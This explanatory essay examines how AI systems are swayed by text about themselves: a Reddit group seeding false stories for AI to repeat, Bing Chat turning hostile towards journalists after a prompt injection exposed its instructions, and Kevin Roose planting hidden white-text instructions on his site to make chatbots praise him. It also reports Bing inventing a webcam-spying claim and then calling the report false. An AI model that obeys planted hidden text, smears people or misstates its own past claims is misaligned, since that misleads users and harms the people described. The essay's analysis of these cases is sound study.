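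AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers (r/poison in the article, r/poisonai according to Reddit's spokesperson) that publishes false stories for AI systems to pick up. The main example is DuckDuckGo's search summary, which told users that President Trump had died of rabies and appears to have been corrected since. A search summary can repeat a post without any change to the model's weights, so this answer doesn't show that the model "absorbed" the story, as AdNews writes.

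The group may still hope to affect training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement that aims to make future models less reliable. To show that the group had succeeded, someone would have to find the rabies story in a model that had no search tool and was trained on the posts, but not in an older version. AdNews gives no such example, so its report is evidence of an effect on search, not of damage to a model.

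### Sydney and the articles about it

Microsoft's Bing Chat, internally named Sydney, was an early case of an assistant responding to news about itself. According to Willison's timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat*, Microsoft announced the product on February 7, 2023. Three days later, Ars Technica reported that a prompt injection had revealed its hidden instructions.

A Reddit user then confronted Bing with that report. According to GeekWire, Bing called it a "hoax" by someone who wanted to harm it. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica wrote about this response on February 14, and Bing later called him "the culprit and the enemy", as quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist*. Bing could find coverage of itself because it could read web sources, according to an Ars Technica explanation quoted in beSpacific's *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica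 article*.

Retrieval best explains how Bing could discuss these articles, because they were only days old. But the 2023 articles can't have started the hostile behaviour, because Willison also found a forum post from November 2022 in which a user complained about a misbehaving chatbot called "Sidney". According to *Bing Unbound*, Microsoft said that long conversations confused the model, and it limited users to five messages per session. Training, the system prompt and users' provocations could also have contributed to the hostile tone. Microsoft could have measured the articles' effect by running the same conversations many times with and without them.

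Bing's statements about itself did not help identify which route produced its answers. In a chat with journalists at The Verge, it generated a claim that it had spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams, which Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) says it almost certainly could not do. When a Verge editor asked about this, Bing's first reply was that the site's article was false. After a reminder about a screenshot, its reply was that the claim had been a joke.

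### Kevin Roose's reputation

The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published an unsettling conversation with Sydney in February 2023. He later noticed that other chatbots described him in hostile terms. When he asked Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about him, it replied "I hate Kevin Roose", according to the writer Rohit Bhargava.

Roose thought training was responsible. In a passage quoted by Longreads, he wrote that the systems had "learned to associate my name with the demise of a prominent chatbot". This is plausible, because Llama 3 came out more than a year after the Sydney story, which many outlets had covered. Georgia Tech's *How Do You Change a Chatbot’s Mind?* (2024) quotes Mark Riedl, a researcher there, who told Roose that a model can memorise text from the internet. But a chatbot with web search could also have found the old articles, and a question about a model's feelings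 encourages a dramatic reply.

According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, Roose tried to improve his reputation in 2024 by adding flattering text to his website in white letters on a white background, along with coded instructions for AI models. Within days, chatbots began to praise him and left out the negative coverage unless he asked about it. Roose admitted that the change could be a coincidence.

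As a marker, he had also written in the hidden text that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT mentioned the prize but described it as humorous and untrue. The mention is strong evidence that the hidden text reached ChatGPT, and the speed suggests that it did so through retrieval. It doesn't show that the text caused the praise, since ChatGPT recognised at least one of its claims as a joke. It also doesn't show that the other chatbots read the page.

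Training may therefore have caused some of the hostility, and retrieval some of the praise. Researchers can still test whether training caused hostility, because Meta published Llama 3's weights and anyone can run the model without search. They could ask it many times about Roose and other technology columnists, then ask a model whose training data ended before February 2023 the same questions. If only Llama 3 was hostile, and only towards Roose, the Sydney coverage would be the likely cause.
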